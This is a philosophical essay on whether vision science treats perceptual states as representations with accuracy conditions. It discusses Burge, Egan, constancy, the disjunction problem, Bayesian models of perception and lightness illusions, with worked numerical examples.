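Segal also has to limit how broad a state's content can be. In the earlier example, a grey sheet lit nine times as strongly on one half put a simple visual system into the same state as white paper next to black. If a state's content covered everything that could produce it, this state would represent a difference in either reflectance or lighting. It would then be accurate for the sheet, and there would be no illusion. Segal could answer that the system's task is to separate reflectance from lighting, so the state represents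 reflectance alone. That seems right, but then the task makes the content more specific than the system's ability to tell things apart does, and Burge can say the same about the shadow.

Martin Davies defended Burge's side in 1991 with an example that Egan describes. A component of a visual system, called the "visex", works out the structure of surfaces from the disparity between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component, the "audex", works out properties of sounds in the auditory system of a real or imaginary creature. A content broad enough for both would have to cover surfaces and sounds, which is much less plausible than the content "crack or shadow". Davies's argument depends on Marr identifying a component's states by their job in the larger system, and Marr does explain stereo matching by its job of recovering distance.

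Egan replies that swapping the two components would not change how either creature behaves, so the components are computationally the same. Even if Davies is right about what they represent, his example supports a weaker conclusion than Burge's. The creature that uses the component for seeing differs physically from the one that uses it for hearing, so an individualist about whole people can accept the example.

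*Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (1996) argues against Burge and Davies, on different grounds from Segal's, and against Lawrence Shapiro, who thought the whole debate misguided. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge*, Burge now rests his position mainly on a 2010 argument that the nature of states about the environment depends partly on causal relations between the individual and the environment.

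### Representation without content

Noam Chomsky thinks that Burge misreads Marr. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, quotes Chomsky as saying that no notion like "content" or "representation of" figures in Marr's theory. Marr describes vision as a mapping from one representation to another, and Chomsky takes "representation" here to name a structure inside the perceiver by its role in processing. We can call something a unicorn picture to say what kind of picture it is, even though there is no unicorn that it depicts. On this reading, "edge representation" likewise says what kind of structure something is, and describing the structure as representing an edge is a convenience of Marr's informal presentation.

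Marr's definitions give Chomsky some support. Marr defines a representation as a formal system, and he says that "formal" implies only a set of symbols with rules for putting them together. He also calls the array of brightness values at the retina a representation, although Burge would class it as registration. Marr's use of the word "representation" in *Vision* therefore doesn't support Burge's view by itself.

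But on the same page as the remark about symbols and rules, Marr explains that machines of this sort use symbols to stand for things. Chomsky can dismiss this as informal too, but he would find it harder to dismiss the theory of stereo vision. Marr's argument there is meant to prove that a matching is physically correct, meaning that the paired items come from the same place on a surface. Without reference to surfaces, there would be nothing to prove. So the theory relates what happens inside the perceiver to the world, though this does not yet show that the relation is one of content.

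Egan herself objects, first, that if a representation is just any internal state that plays a part in processing, far too many things will count as representations. Chomsky could probably accept this, since little in his account depends on the word. Her second, more serious objection is that describing only the internal structures would not show that one had explained *seeing*. Vision scientists want to explain how we see what is where, which is an ability to get things right about the scene. Egan nevertheless agrees with Chomsky that talk of representing belongs to the informal presentation.

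Against Chomsky, Marr's practice shows that the environment has a place in the theory itself. Marr uses facts about surfaces to explain why the visual system computes what it does, which is a top-level question. But saying that these facts justify the computation is weaker than saying that content identifies the system's states. If matter were a fine spray and there were no smooth surfaces, the cells in Marr and Poggio's network would still switch on and off by the same rules, and we could still say what function the network computes. We would only lose our reason to expect the matches to be correct.

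Burge might answer that Marr puts "what" and "why" on the same level, so the network in the spray would need a different computational theory. It would, because nobody could justify assuming continuity there. But premise 2 also requires the network's states to differ in kind in the spray, and nothing in Marr's account of stereo vision or edges implies that they do.

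## Whether constancy separates representing from sensing

Burge thinks that perceptual constancy, unlike Marr's constraints alone, gives a reason to treat perceptual states as accurate or inaccurate by nature. In a passage that Adams and Maher quote, he calls constancies "necessary as well as sufficient for perceptual objectification and perceptual representation". Objectification is his word for separating what happens at the sense organ from what it indicates about the surroundings. On this view, a creature represents if it has even one constancy, and otherwise only registers information.

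### One property through changing input

When the 10 cm disc moves back from 1 m to 2 m, its visual angle halves, so something else must stay the same for a perceiver with size constancy. The explanation has to refer to the disc's size, and on this explanation the visual system attributes that size to the disc at both distances. According to Ganson and colleagues, this idea is appealing because attributing a property to something seems to make it possible to be right or wrong.

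Burge calls the laws that favour some possible causes of a stimulus over others "formation principles". They work like assumptions about the environment, although he denies that the system reasons with them. Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, gives examples for lightness. A fuzzy boundary between light and dark usually comes from a shadow, and a sharp one from a change of colour or material. A ratio above 10 to 1 across the boundary also suggests a difference in lighting. If someone shines a spotlight with very sharp edges on a pavement, these usually reliable principles lead the visual system to mistake the lit patch for a different material.

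Ganson and colleagues test Burge's criterion on four cases, asking whether each involves a constancy and whether the system needs assumptions of this kind.

| Case | Assumptions | Constancy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the disparity between the eyes' images | Yes | No |
| Distance from the convergence of the eyes | No | No |
| Direction of movement in the fruit fly | No | Yes |
| Rigid behaviour that a constancy triggers | Yes | Yes |

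### Seeing how far away things are

To see distance from disparity, the visual system must match the two eyes' images, which requires assumptions such as Marr and Poggio's uniqueness and continuity. Burge wants to call the result perception, but Ganson and colleagues deny that it involves a constancy. If both claims are right, perception does not require constancy.

Burge answers that there is a distance constancy. A red circle, a blue square and a rough black body in motion stimulate the eye very differently, but we can see all three as equally far away. Ganson and colleagues accept that distance perception is stable in this way, but they deny that psychologists would call it a constancy. A grey card looks the same grey when someone cuts it into a new shape, and nobody calls that lightness constancy. Lightness constancy interests psychologists because the visual system has to separate reflectance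 from illumination, and Ganson and colleagues find no similar problem for distance. If any stability counted as a constancy, still tasting juniper in slightly diluted gin would count too, and Burge could no longer use constancy to separate perception from sensation.

Burge could point instead to depth constancy, which Ganson and colleagues distinguish from distance constancy. Suppose someone whose eyes are 6.3 cm apart looks into a bowl 10 cm deep. The disparity between the rim and the bottom is about 0.33 degrees if the rim is 1 m away, but only about 0.09 degrees at 2 m. For the bowl to look equally deep both times, the visual system has to allow for its distance. So disparity does contribute to a constancy that psychologists recognise. But this does not show that constancy is necessary, because a creature might use disparity to see how far away things are without being able to see their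 depth as constant.

Convergence is harder for Burge. When you look at something nearby, your eyes turn inwards until both point at it. The angle between the two lines of sight is called the vergence angle, and the visual system can get it from signals about the position of the eyes. If the eyes are a distance *I* apart and the point they fixate is straight ahead, its distance *d* depends on the vergence angle γ:

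*d* = *I* / (2 tan(γ/2))

For eyes 6.3 cm apart and a vergence angle of 3.6 degrees, half the angle is 1.8 degrees, and its tangent is about 0.0314. So *d* is 6.3 / 0.0628, or about 100 cm. This is the same triangle as in the example of the disc, but there both the size of the disc and its distance were unknown. Here the distance between the eyes is fixed, so only one answer fits. (If the point is off to one side, the system also needs the angle by which the two eyes have turned together.)

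The method becomes less accurate with distance. An error of a tenth of a degree changes the estimated distance by about 3 cm at 1 m, but by more than a metre at 6 m. Ganson and colleagues put the limit of useful convergence at about six metres, and some psychologists doubt that people use convergence to see distance at all. Within the method's range, however, geometry gives the distance without any assumptions about what the environment is usually like.

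Burge calls convergence "one of the simplest constancy capacities", so he can't easily give it up. He answers that the geometry doesn't determine that anything is *at* the point where the lines of sight cross, and that abnormal stimulation can produce illusions. Ganson and colleagues reply that convergence only has to give the distance to that point. Burge does have a point about things seen there. With suitable prisms in front of your eyes, you would have to converge them by 3.6 degrees to look at a disc that was not 1 m away. Seeing the disc as 1 m away therefore depends on a sort of assumption that light has travelled in straight lines, and that assumption can be false. But equally weak assumptions are also present in cases where Burge does not want to find representation.

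### The fly's turn and the frog's snap

A fruit fly turns in the direction its surroundings move. If they move left, its turn to the left makes the image move right. If the fly also responded to this second movement, it would keep turning back and forth. It therefore has to tell its own movements from those of the world, and Ganson and colleagues think it plausible that it uses signals from its own motor commands. Suppose the fly turns 10 degrees to the left and the image moves 10 degrees to the right. The two sum to zero, so the world has stayed still. The fly can respond in the same way to a still world even when the image moves. This is a constancy of direction, but it only requires the fly to add two signals.

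Burge says of similar cases, "Here we have computation without representation". He would probably say the same of the fly, and so conclude that not all direction constancies are genuine. Ganson and colleagues find this ad hoc. That seems too harsh, because Burge values constancies for taking a system beyond its input, and the fly's constancy doesn't do that. But if this is his reason, then representation depends on overcoming ambiguity, and constancy is only a common sign that a system does so.

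Convergence must then be excluded too, because the angle and the distance between the eyes determine the target's distance without ambiguity. Burge could still include it because prisms can fool it, but the fly can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a drop of glue holds the fly's head still. The fly sends the command to turn 10 degrees left, the image doesn't move, and the sum of the command and the image motion indicates that the world has moved 10 degrees left. If the possibility of such errors makes convergence representational, it does the same for the fly's calculation.

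Burge would do better to give up the claim that convergence alone is enough for perceiving distance. Ganson and colleagues would call this revising psychology from the armchair, since seeing distance by convergence is supposed to be a paradigm of perception. But people also see distance by disparity, which is an ambiguous cue, so Burge could still hold that people perceive distance. He would only have to deny that a creature relying on convergence alone does.

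The fourth case does not depend on how we define constancy. Frogs are a good example, though Ganson and colleagues don't use them. Adams and Maher quote a summary by Peter Schulte, according to which scientists first thought that frogs snap at any small dark spot moving on the retina. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore large distant objects that cast small spots, and snap at small near objects that cast large ones. Frogs therefore have size constancy. But suppose that the snap is a fixed reaction.

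Ganson and colleagues borrow a test from Dretske. A rat learns that white walls in a maze lead to treats, and heads for them. If the treats stopped, the rat would eventually stop too, so what white walls indicate helps to explain its behavior. A frog with a fixed reaction would go on snapping even if the state that triggers the snap stopped indicating small moving things, so the state's physical effects explain the snap without any help from its content.

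According to Ganson and colleagues, Burge discusses inflexible behaviour of this kind but not this worry about it. He objects to Dretske that learning presupposes representation, presumably because a rat has to see that a wall is white before it can learn where white walls lead. He can also reply that Dretske's test is about why the frog snaps, whereas his own argument is about how the frog's state forms. Ganson and colleagues concede that constancy and assumptions help to explain how a creature can discriminate more than its input allows. So their fourth case shows that the content may not explain the behaviour, but the content could still explain something else. However, by his own test of triviality, Burge still has to show that correlation and biological function could not explain how the frog's state forms, and the fact that frogs have size constancy does not show this.

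Olin, another critic Springle mentions, argues that Burge has not established the distinction between perception and mere sensation. One difficulty is that some constancies may rest on stable features of the stimulation itself. For example, the ratios between the responses of colour-sensitive cells in the retina could in principle support colour constancy, and a system that relied on them might only be registering something at the eye. Another difficulty is that smell, which Burge classes as sensation, can also be stable. When mice learn that an odour goes with food, receptor cells in the nose adjust their sensitivity, which helps them recognise the odour at different concentrations.

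Burge has a good answer to the first difficulty. As the unevenly lit grey sheet showed, the visual system can't determine from a ratio alone whether the surfaces or the lighting differ. If it uses other cues to decide, it does more than register the ratio. He could say that the mice only keep registering a chemical at the nose. That may be right, but he would then be relying on the absence of ambiguity about distant causes instead of using constancy as the test.

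### What makes a constancy response mistaken

Adams and Maher ask why it should matter that constancies concern things at a distance. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped too low. If an animal shivers when its temperature is normal, the shiver indicates something false, yet Burge does not count it as a misrepresentation. A size constancy mechanism has the function of indicating an object's size, and it too can go wrong. Adams and Maher can't see how a malfunction could become an inaccuracy just because the indicated condition is outside the body rather than inside it.

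Burge answers that the constancy mechanism separates reality from appearance. They reply that it only separates two real things, the object and the retinal image, and that the image isn't an appearance because it doesn't represent anything. They also don't see why it should matter that the image varies. A sphere casts much the same image from every side, but seeing a sphere is presumably no less representational than seeing a cube. This is a good objection to treating distance as the mark of representation, but it is less effective against treating ambiguity as the mark, because a sphere's image is also ambiguous, since a flat disc could have cast the same outline.

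Adams and Maher propose that a response counts as inaccurate only if the system it belongs to can change its behaviour in response to such errors. You may say that a window ought to be shut, but that standard is yours, because the window can do nothing about it. They think the same is true of constancy mechanisms, which make regular errors that they can't correct. For example, size mechanisms often let the size of the image influence the result, so distant things look somewhat too small (under-constancy). A constancy mechanism could still be part of a system that corrects itself. They suggest that vervet monkeys might be an example, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for giving alarm calls when no predator is there.

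The proposal explains why we do not call a shiver inaccurate, but it seems too demanding. Someone who knows that the fish is red may still see it as blue, whatever they do. Adams and Maher can answer that the *person* can check the fish and act accordingly, even though their colour vision can't. But an animal might have the same colour vision and no way of checking. It would be odd if its state were not inaccurate just because the animal could never find out. Being able to correct an error is good evidence that a creature has a standard, but it is less clear that a creature must have this ability to be in error.

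### Appropriate instead of accurate

Springle draws a different lesson from under-constancy. She argues that if perception aimed to attribute objective sizes, we should expect full constancy, and the walls of a long hallway would not look as though they converge. In the experiments she reviews, the results depend on the instructions, as they did with Arend and Reeves's colour patches. Subjects tend to show under-constancy or, at best, full constancy when they report how large something *looks*, but they show full constancy or overestimate the size when they report how large they think it *is*.

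She also describes Granrud's work on children. Between the ages of 5 and 10, children learn to reason about how distance affects apparent size. Those who couldn't yet do so gave the same answers whichever instruction they received. Granrud concludes that constancy at far distances comes from judgement rather than perception.

This weakens the case for full constancy in perception, but Burge does not need constancy to be perfect. A disc that looks slightly smaller at 2 m than at 1 m still looks much closer to the same size than to half the size. Calling the result *under*-constancy also compares the disc's apparent size with its actual size. Springle could answer that the experimenter makes this comparison, and that it does not show that the visual system has the function of getting sizes right.

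She suggests that perception has the function of guiding action. On her proposal, a perceptual state instructs the perceiver to do something rather than describing the scene. The instruction is appropriate if and only if following it in that situation would satisfy the need that the action serves. She cites Karen Neander's observation that scientists who study the brains and behaviour of frogs and toads rarely talk about accuracy or a state's content, but do talk about whether a response is appropriate.

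A perceptual state can be accurate without its instruction being appropriate, and vice versa. If a frog's state attributes a width of 5 mm to a fly that is 7 mm wide, and the frog catches it, the state is inaccurate but the instruction to snap was appropriate. If the state attributes the right size to what is actually a pellet, the state is accurate but the instruction was inappropriate. Springle's proposal therefore gives perceptual states conditions of success without Burge's accuracy conditions.

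This explanation is at least as good as Burge's for a frog, since we learn about a frog's vision mostly from what it does. It works less well for people in a laboratory. When someone reports that a disc looks 10 cm across, they may not need to do anything about it, and the psychologist still wants to know why it looks that size. Springle could say that the report expresses a judgement, but she would have to say the same about a very large part of vision science.

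### This size, or whatever looks like it

Even if a constancy shows that a state represents something, we still have to explain why it represents one property and not a list of alternatives. In the dark room, the 20 cm disc at 2 m can put a viewer in the same state as the 10 cm disc at 1 m. The state might represent "10 cm across, or anything else that produces this state", in which case it would be accurate whenever it occurs. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the rival content has the form "F or G".

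Burge replies that philosophers raise the problem without looking at the science, where biologists have already identified the property the frog represents. According to Altschul, he argues that biologists explain what frogs do by referring to whole bodies, not to parts of flies or brief stages of a fly's life. The frog does not represent light rays either, because they change while its perception stays constant. He thinks there is some evidence that the frog represents a moving body of a certain size and shape.

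Altschul accepts all this, and agrees that Burge has explained why the frog represents a moving body and not something else that regularly comes with one. But Altschul points out that this doesn't explain why the frog doesn't represent "a moving body, or a row of still ones arranged to look like one". Biological facts don't settle the matter, because a frog does equally well on either description in a pond where its visual state is nearly always caused by a moving body.

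Altschul tries to complete the reply with Burge's anti-individualism, the view that a state's content depends partly on the environment in which the perceptual system evolved. Fred comes from our world, where sharp boundaries usually mean a change of colour or material. His twin comes from a world where they usually mean a change in lighting. Someone moves the twin to Fred's side without his knowing, and both look at the sharp edge of a puddle on a pavement. Fred sees a change of material and is right, while his twin sees a change in lighting and is wrong. If both states had the content "a change of material or a change in lighting", both men would be right. Altschul concludes that anyone who accepts Burge's anti-individualism must reject the "or" content.

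This conclusion depends on anti-individualism. Gabriel Segal would say that one state covers both cracks and shadows, so he would deny that the twin is wrong.

The explanation of constancy offers better support. Psychologists say that the sharpness of a boundary affects what people see because it helps the visual system tell a change of material from a change in lighting. If the resulting state meant "one or the other", the system would not have told them apart, and it would be unclear why it used the cue. Similarly, distance cues help the system tell a small near disc from a large far one, and using them would be pointless if the state covered both. So the science gives a reason to choose one property, provided that we describe the system as telling things apart. An opponent can still say that the cues only make the state correlate better with one cause than with the other. On that description,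 the dark room breaks the correlation, and we don't have to call the viewer's state inaccurate.

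## What Bayesian models of perception attribute to the perceiver

Bayesian models of perception quantify how cues help the visual system tell one cause from another. They describe it as assigning probabilities to hypotheses about the scene and revising those probabilities when a stimulus arrives. Michael Rescorla argues that we can't say what these probabilities are about unless we treat the visual system as representing the scene. If he is right, an opponent of Burge can't redescribe the models in terms of correlation alone.

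### Bayes' rule and the choice of an estimate

Suppose a sheet of paper sends 90 units of light to the eye, and the lamp above it gives either 100 units or 900. As before, white paper reflects 90 percent of the light and black paper reflects 10 percent, so the sheet is either white paper in dim light or black paper in bright light. Suppose also that white and black sheets are equally common and that the lamp is dim nine times out of ten.

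The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the input. It is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for white paper in dim light, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for black paper in bright light. The likelihood is the probability of the input given the hypothesis. It is 1 in both cases, because each would send exactly 90 units. The other two combinations would send 810 or 10 units, so their likelihood is 0. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after the input *E*:

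P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

P(*E*) is the total probability of receiving 90 units, which is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The posterior for white paper is therefore 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

Suppose a second sheet under the same lamp sends 810 units. Paper can't reflect more light than it receives, so the lamp must be bright and the first sheet must be black. The first sheet's luminance is still 90, but the posterior for white has dropped from 0.9 to 0. A Bayesian model can therefore explain why the same luminance looks white in some surroundings and black in others. In 1997 David Brainard and William Freeman proposed a model of colour constancy based on the same principle. It combines priors over the spectra of lights and surfaces with the responses of the eye's receptors to many surfaces under one light, to estimate the light and the surfaces together.

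Properties such as speed and size vary continuously, so modellers usually replace the separate probabilities with a curve called a probability density. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the property lies between them. For a distal property *x* and a sensory signal *y*, the rule becomes

p(*x* | *y*) ∝ p(*x*) × p(*y* | *x*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a curve of the right shape, which we then scale so that the total area is 1.

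The posterior spreads probability over many values, but we normally see a thing as having one size or speed. Most models therefore add a step that picks the estimate with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that the posterior for a disc's diameter is 0.4 for 10 cm, 0.3 for 19 cm and 0.3 for 21 cm. If only an exactly correct estimate is any use, the best choice is 10 cm. If being within 1 cm is good enough, the best choice is 20 cm, although the posterior gives no probability to that exact size. Brainard and Freeman used a loss of this second kind, which rewards approximately correct estimates. Either way, we need a true value to measure the loss against. Not every model minimises expected loss, however. Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, mentions one that picks its estimate at random, with chances that match the posterior.

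### A preference for slow speeds

The best-known Bayesian explanation of an illusion concerns moving patterns, which look slower when their contrast is low. Suppose that the visual system's prior over velocities along a line is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation σₚ of 10 degrees per second. (Vision scientists measure speed across the visual field in degrees of visual angle.) Suppose also that the signal is a measurement *y* of the velocity, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The posterior is then another Gaussian, and its peak, which is also its mean, is at

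*x*\* = *y* × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²)

For a measurement of 10 degrees per second and noise of 2.5, the estimate is 10 × 100 / 106.25, or about 9.4. If the noise is 10, the estimate is 10 × 100 / 200 = 5. The second estimate is lower because the prior has more influence when the measurement is less reliable. A low-contrast pattern provides less information about its motion, so it should look slower.

*Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) showed that the same idea also explains errors about direction. The motion near any point on a long, straight edge only shows how fast the edge is moving at right angles to itself. Infinitely many velocities fit this measurement, and the slowest is at right angles to the edge. A rhombus has sides in two directions, and only one velocity fits both, but people don't always see that velocity. A narrow, slanting rhombus that moves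 horizontally seems to move horizontally at high contrast and diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one seems to move horizontally at both.

Earlier researchers had proposed separate rules for such cases. One rule picks the velocity that fits both pairs of sides, and another averages the two velocities at right angles to them. Weiss and colleagues replaced these with a single estimate. In a simplified version with one measurement for each pair of sides, the estimate is the velocity that minimises

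(mismatch with first pair)² + (mismatch with second pair)² + (σ²/σₚ²) × speed²

where a mismatch is the difference between the measured speed at right angles to the sides and the speed that the candidate velocity would produce there. For example, take a rhombus moving horizontally at 10 degrees per second. If it is narrow, let the directions at right angles to its sides be 40 and 50 degrees above the horizontal. If it is fat, let them be 5 and 85 degrees.

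| Rhombus | σ²/σₚ² | Estimated direction above the horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, high contrast | 0.001 | 2 degrees |
| Narrow, low contrast | 0.1 | 37 degrees |
| Fat, low contrast | 0.1 | 1 degree |

The narrow rhombus's sides are nearly parallel, so the measurements hardly constrain its speed along its sides. When contrast is low, the preference for slow speeds therefore removes most of that component from the estimated motion, which becomes diagonal.

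To test this, Weiss and colleagues showed three subjects low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, with 100 presentations each, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a computer mouse. The model fitted the answers closely. It has one free parameter, the ratio σ/σₚ, which the researchers set by hand. Making the ratio ten times larger or smaller changed the curve but not its general shape, and no setting could have made the model more accurate about thin rhombuses than about fat ones, so the model could have failed the test.

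The model also reproduced the main patterns in published data on single gratings, overlapping gratings and lines. In one of these experiments, subjects who had to say which way low-contrast lines were moving did far worse than chance, and so did the model. But people's judgements of a grating's relative speed depend on the ratio between two contrasts and hardly at all on how high both are, which the simple model does not predict. A more elaborate version does better.

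Geisler, a vision scientist at the University of Texas, took the results to suggest that human vision may be closer to optimal than people once believed. But the model is optimal only if slow motion really is more common than fast motion, and Weiss and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for their prior or for their assumptions about noise. They also reset the parameter for each experiment. They did show that one assumption about speed can replace several rules that researchers had introduced case by case.

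### Combining sight and touch

Reliability matters in the same way when two senses provide information about one property. Ernst and Banks (2002) had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, touch or both. The subjects saw the ridge in a mirror through stereo glasses, while devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger simulated its feel. The researchers could therefore make the seen height differ from the felt height. They could also make vision less reliable by randomly shifting the dots on the displayed surface in depth.

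They first measured each sense alone, by asking which of two ridges was taller. The threshold, the difference in height that subjects needed to answer correctly 84 percent of the time, was about 8.5 percent of the ridge's height for touch. For vision it rose from about 4 percent without noise to about 20 percent with the most noise. If the errors of the two senses are independent and Gaussian, the most precise combined estimate is a weighted average in which each sense's weight is proportional to 1/σ². Since thresholds are proportional to σ, the weight for vision is

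*w*ᵥ = *T*ₕ² / (*T*ᵥ² + *T*ₕ²)

where *T*ₕ is the threshold for touch and *T*ᵥ the threshold for vision. This gives vision a weight of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise. So if a ridge looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high, it should seem about 56.9 mm high in the first case and 52.9 mm in the second.

Subjects then looked at and felt pairs of ridges at the same time. In one ridge of each pair, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. The researchers worked out how much weight each sense had received from the height at which the other ridge seemed equal to this one. The weights were close to the predicted ones, although the noise varied at random from trial to trial and each ridge appeared for only a second. Subjects were also more precise with both senses than with either one, by roughly the predicted amount. Gepshtein, Johannes Burge and colleagues (2005) treat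 this gain in precision as the sign of nearly optimal combination. They report that a second study had also found the gain, and that the seen and felt objects were in the same place in both studies.

Ernst and Banks assume a uniform prior, which treats all heights as equally likely, so their experiment supports the claim that perceivers weight the senses by reliability but not the claim that they use priors. They also suggest that the brain could weight the senses correctly without calculating how reliable each one is. If some neurons respond to seen heights and others to felt heights, multiplying the two patterns of response would give more influence to the one with the sharper peak.

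### Represented speeds and sizes

Rescorla counts a property of a mental state as representational if it contributes, or could contribute, to the conditions under which the state is accurate, true or fulfilled. He argues that Bayesian models include such properties both in the description of what is to be explained and in the explanation. For example, psychologists want to know why a ridge seems 57 mm high, and the estimate of 57 mm is accurate only if the ridge has that height. The prior and the posterior assign probabilities to hypotheses about height, and we distinguish these hypotheses by the heights they represent. According to Rescorla, we could not say which prior a model contains without mentioning represented heights.

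Rescorla denies that the mathematics alone could identify the prior. A curve with a standard deviation of 10 could describe a prior over horizontal positions as well as one over velocities. The curve also depends on the units. A standard deviation of 10 degrees per second is 600 minutes of arc per second, so changing units makes the curve 60 times wider, but the visual system's prior stays the same. Rescorla concludes that the curve is only the theorist's tool and that the credal state, an assignment of subjective probabilities to hypotheses, is psychologically real. Egan disagrees because she treats talk of speeds and sizes as a gloss on a mathematical theory.

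The point about units shows that a number or a curve alone isn't enough to identify the state, but it doesn't show that we need accuracy conditions to identify it. A thermometer reading of 20 is also uninformative until we know that it is a temperature in degrees Celsius. Yet in Burge's terms, a column of mercury at most carries information about temperature, rather than representing it. An opponent could similarly say that a prior over speeds is a state with a certain statistical or functional relation to speeds.

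This is harder to do for a prior than for a column of mercury, because the prior for slow speeds does not vary with the speed of the object in view. It would have to be related to how often various speeds occurred in the past, when evolution or learning formed it. The opponent can accept this, but also has to explain how the prior leads to error when nothing has broken down. In the example with noise of 10, the estimate was 5 degrees per second for a measurement of 10. If the object is moving at 10, the visual system has got the speed wrong even though it is doing as well as its information allows. Someone who identifies error with malfunction can't say this. A defender of a more careful functional theory could say that the estimate has the function of matching the speed and fails to do so here, but that is very close to giving the estimate an accuracy condition.

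Rescorla's main example comes from navigation. People who keep track of their position from cues to their own movement often overshoot their target. An older theory held that they add up their speed imperfectly, as if some of the distance leaked away. A newer model says that they have a prior for slow speeds, so they underestimate how fast they are moving and therefore how far they have gone. In a 2018 experiment, subjects overshot by more when researchers made the visual cues to movement less reliable, which only the newer model predicts. Rescorla argues that this model's explanation refers to representation throughout, from the represented speeds in the prior to the overshooting itself, since nobody can overshoot a place without having it as a goal.

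However, the older theory also attributes estimates of speed and position to the navigator, so the experiment favours one representational model over another and does not test whether we could do without representation. Rescorla answers that opponents have not produced a non-representational model that explains the data as well, and that we need not take the bare possibility of one seriously. This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects a rival model to appear, but it is less effective against Egan, who keeps the same models and disputes only how to interpret them.

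### What the probabilities attach to

If a credal state assigns probabilities to hypotheses, what is a hypothesis? Standard probability theory assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes and does not restrict what the outcomes are. For a roll of a die, they can be the numbers from 1 to 6. The prior in the speed example assigns a probability of about 0.15 to the hypothesis that a thing's velocity is between 5 and 10 degrees per second. Rescorla offers three readings of the set that has this probability.

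The hypothesis could be the set of possible worlds in which the object moves at between 5 and 10 degrees per second. This reading directly supplies an accuracy condition, because the hypothesis is true if and only if the actual world is in the set.

Alternatively, it could be a set of physical magnitudes, in this case speeds. A speed is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and the set leaves out whatever is supposed to be moving. Rescorla describes the set as the speeds consistent with the hypothesis's being accurate, which tacitly brings back the claim that something in view has one of those speeds. An opponent could leave this claim out and treat the probabilities as describing only how the visual system's states are statistically related to various speeds, but would still have to explain error without accuracy conditions.

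Rescorla is inclined towards the third reading, though he does not defend it in the book. On this reading, the set contains mental representations, inner items that are in some ways like pictures, maps or sentences, each of which attributes a speed. He defines a mental representation as an item with representational properties, so accuracy conditions are present by definition, and the reading can't persuade anyone who doubts that there are such items. A follower of Chomsky could keep the inner items but deny that they attribute speeds. There would then be no sense in which an estimate of 5 was too slow, but sets of the items could still have probabilities. On one proposal about how a physical system could store probabilities, the probability of a set is the chance that the system draws a sample from it, and a system can draw samples from a set of items that represent nothing.

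All three readings, as Rescorla states them, involve accuracy conditions. These conditions come from the assumption that a hypothesis concerns how fast something is moving, not from probability theory. Rescorla defends that assumption by pointing to what the models are meant to explain.

Even if every hypothesis has an accuracy condition, the credal state may not have one of its own. Suppose the visual system assigns 0.9 to the hypothesis that a sheet is white, and the sheet is black. The hypothesis is false, but assigning it 0.9 may not have been a mistake. In *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, Gross distinguishes two ways to understand such a state. The probability could belong to the system's attitude, so that the system has 0.9 confidence that the sheet is white, or to the content, so that the system represents the sheet as having a 0.9 probability of being white. If it belongs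 to the content, the state has its own accuracy condition, but it can be accurate only if there is an objective probability for it to match. In the lamp example, this could be the proportion of white sheets among those sending 90 units.

Kowalsky's dissertation, *Confidence and Objective Probability Signaling in Perceptual Systems* (2020), which Tyler Burge supervised, makes a similar distinction between what a state represents and its "orientation" towards what it represents. A percept of a red cube is like a belief, and unlike a desire, in that it fails as a percept if the thing is not red or not a cube. Kowalsky argues from experiments on combining the senses that perceptual systems also have levels of confidence, which track how likely a perceptual representation is to be accurate. On that account, even the weights in Ernst and Banks's experiment involve accuracy. But a system could produce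 the right weights without a separate state for reliability, by multiplying neural responses as Ernst and Banks suggest.

The case for accuracy conditions is stronger for the final estimate than for the prior. In the formula for the rhombus, the prior appears only as the constant σ²/σₚ². A system could use that constant without assigning a probability to any speed, so the formula leaves open whether perceivers have priors. But the system would still produce an estimate of velocity, and we could ask whether the rhombus was moving at that velocity. Like Burge, Rescorla attributes the processing, including the prior, to the perceptual system and not to the perceiver. Only the estimate becomes part of how the rhombus looks to the viewer.

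## Illusions as systematic misperception

When an estimate of this kind is wrong, the viewer has an illusion. On the usual definition, someone under an illusion perceives a real thing as having a property it lacks. (In a hallucination, there is nothing to perceive.) Low-contrast patterns that look slower than they are and the red fish that looks blue both fit this definition.

Illusions seem to offer a short route to Burge's conclusion:

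1. In an illusion, the perceiver is in an inaccurate perceptual state.
2. Vision science explains illusions.
3. So vision science is committed to perceptual states that can be inaccurate.

The argument needs a stronger second premise, that the science explains illusions *as* errors. Chemists can explain why holy water freezes at 0 °C without being committed to holiness, because the same explanation works for tap water. Vision scientists might likewise explain what people do when they face a trick surface without needing the idea that anyone sees it inaccurately. The main support for the stronger premise is that perceptual errors are systematic. Theorists predict them from the rules they use to explain why people normally see correctly.

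### One rule for successes and errors

Ganson and colleagues use this to test the assumptions that psychologists attribute to the visual system. A theorist has identified such an assumption only if it explains both why people succeed with poor input and where they fail.

One of their examples is a theory that Alan Gilchrist and his co-workers proposed in *An anchoring theory of lightness perception* (1999). Suppose that one surface sends twice as much light to the eye as its neighbour. They could be white and mid-grey, or dark grey and black. To get from ratios to particular shades, the visual system needs an anchor, and Gilchrist's rule is that the highest luminance counts as white. For surfaces under the same light, Soranzo and Gilchrist (2019), in *Layer and framework theories of lightness*, give the formula

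perceived reflectance = (luminance of the surface / highest luminance) × 90 percent

A card that reflects 45 percent of the light has half the luminance of a white page beside it under any lamp, so the rule correctly assigns it 45 percent. The rule works as long as something white is in view. But if the lightest thing in view reflects only 8.6 percent, the rule still assigns it 90 percent, so it should look about ten times as reflective as it is.

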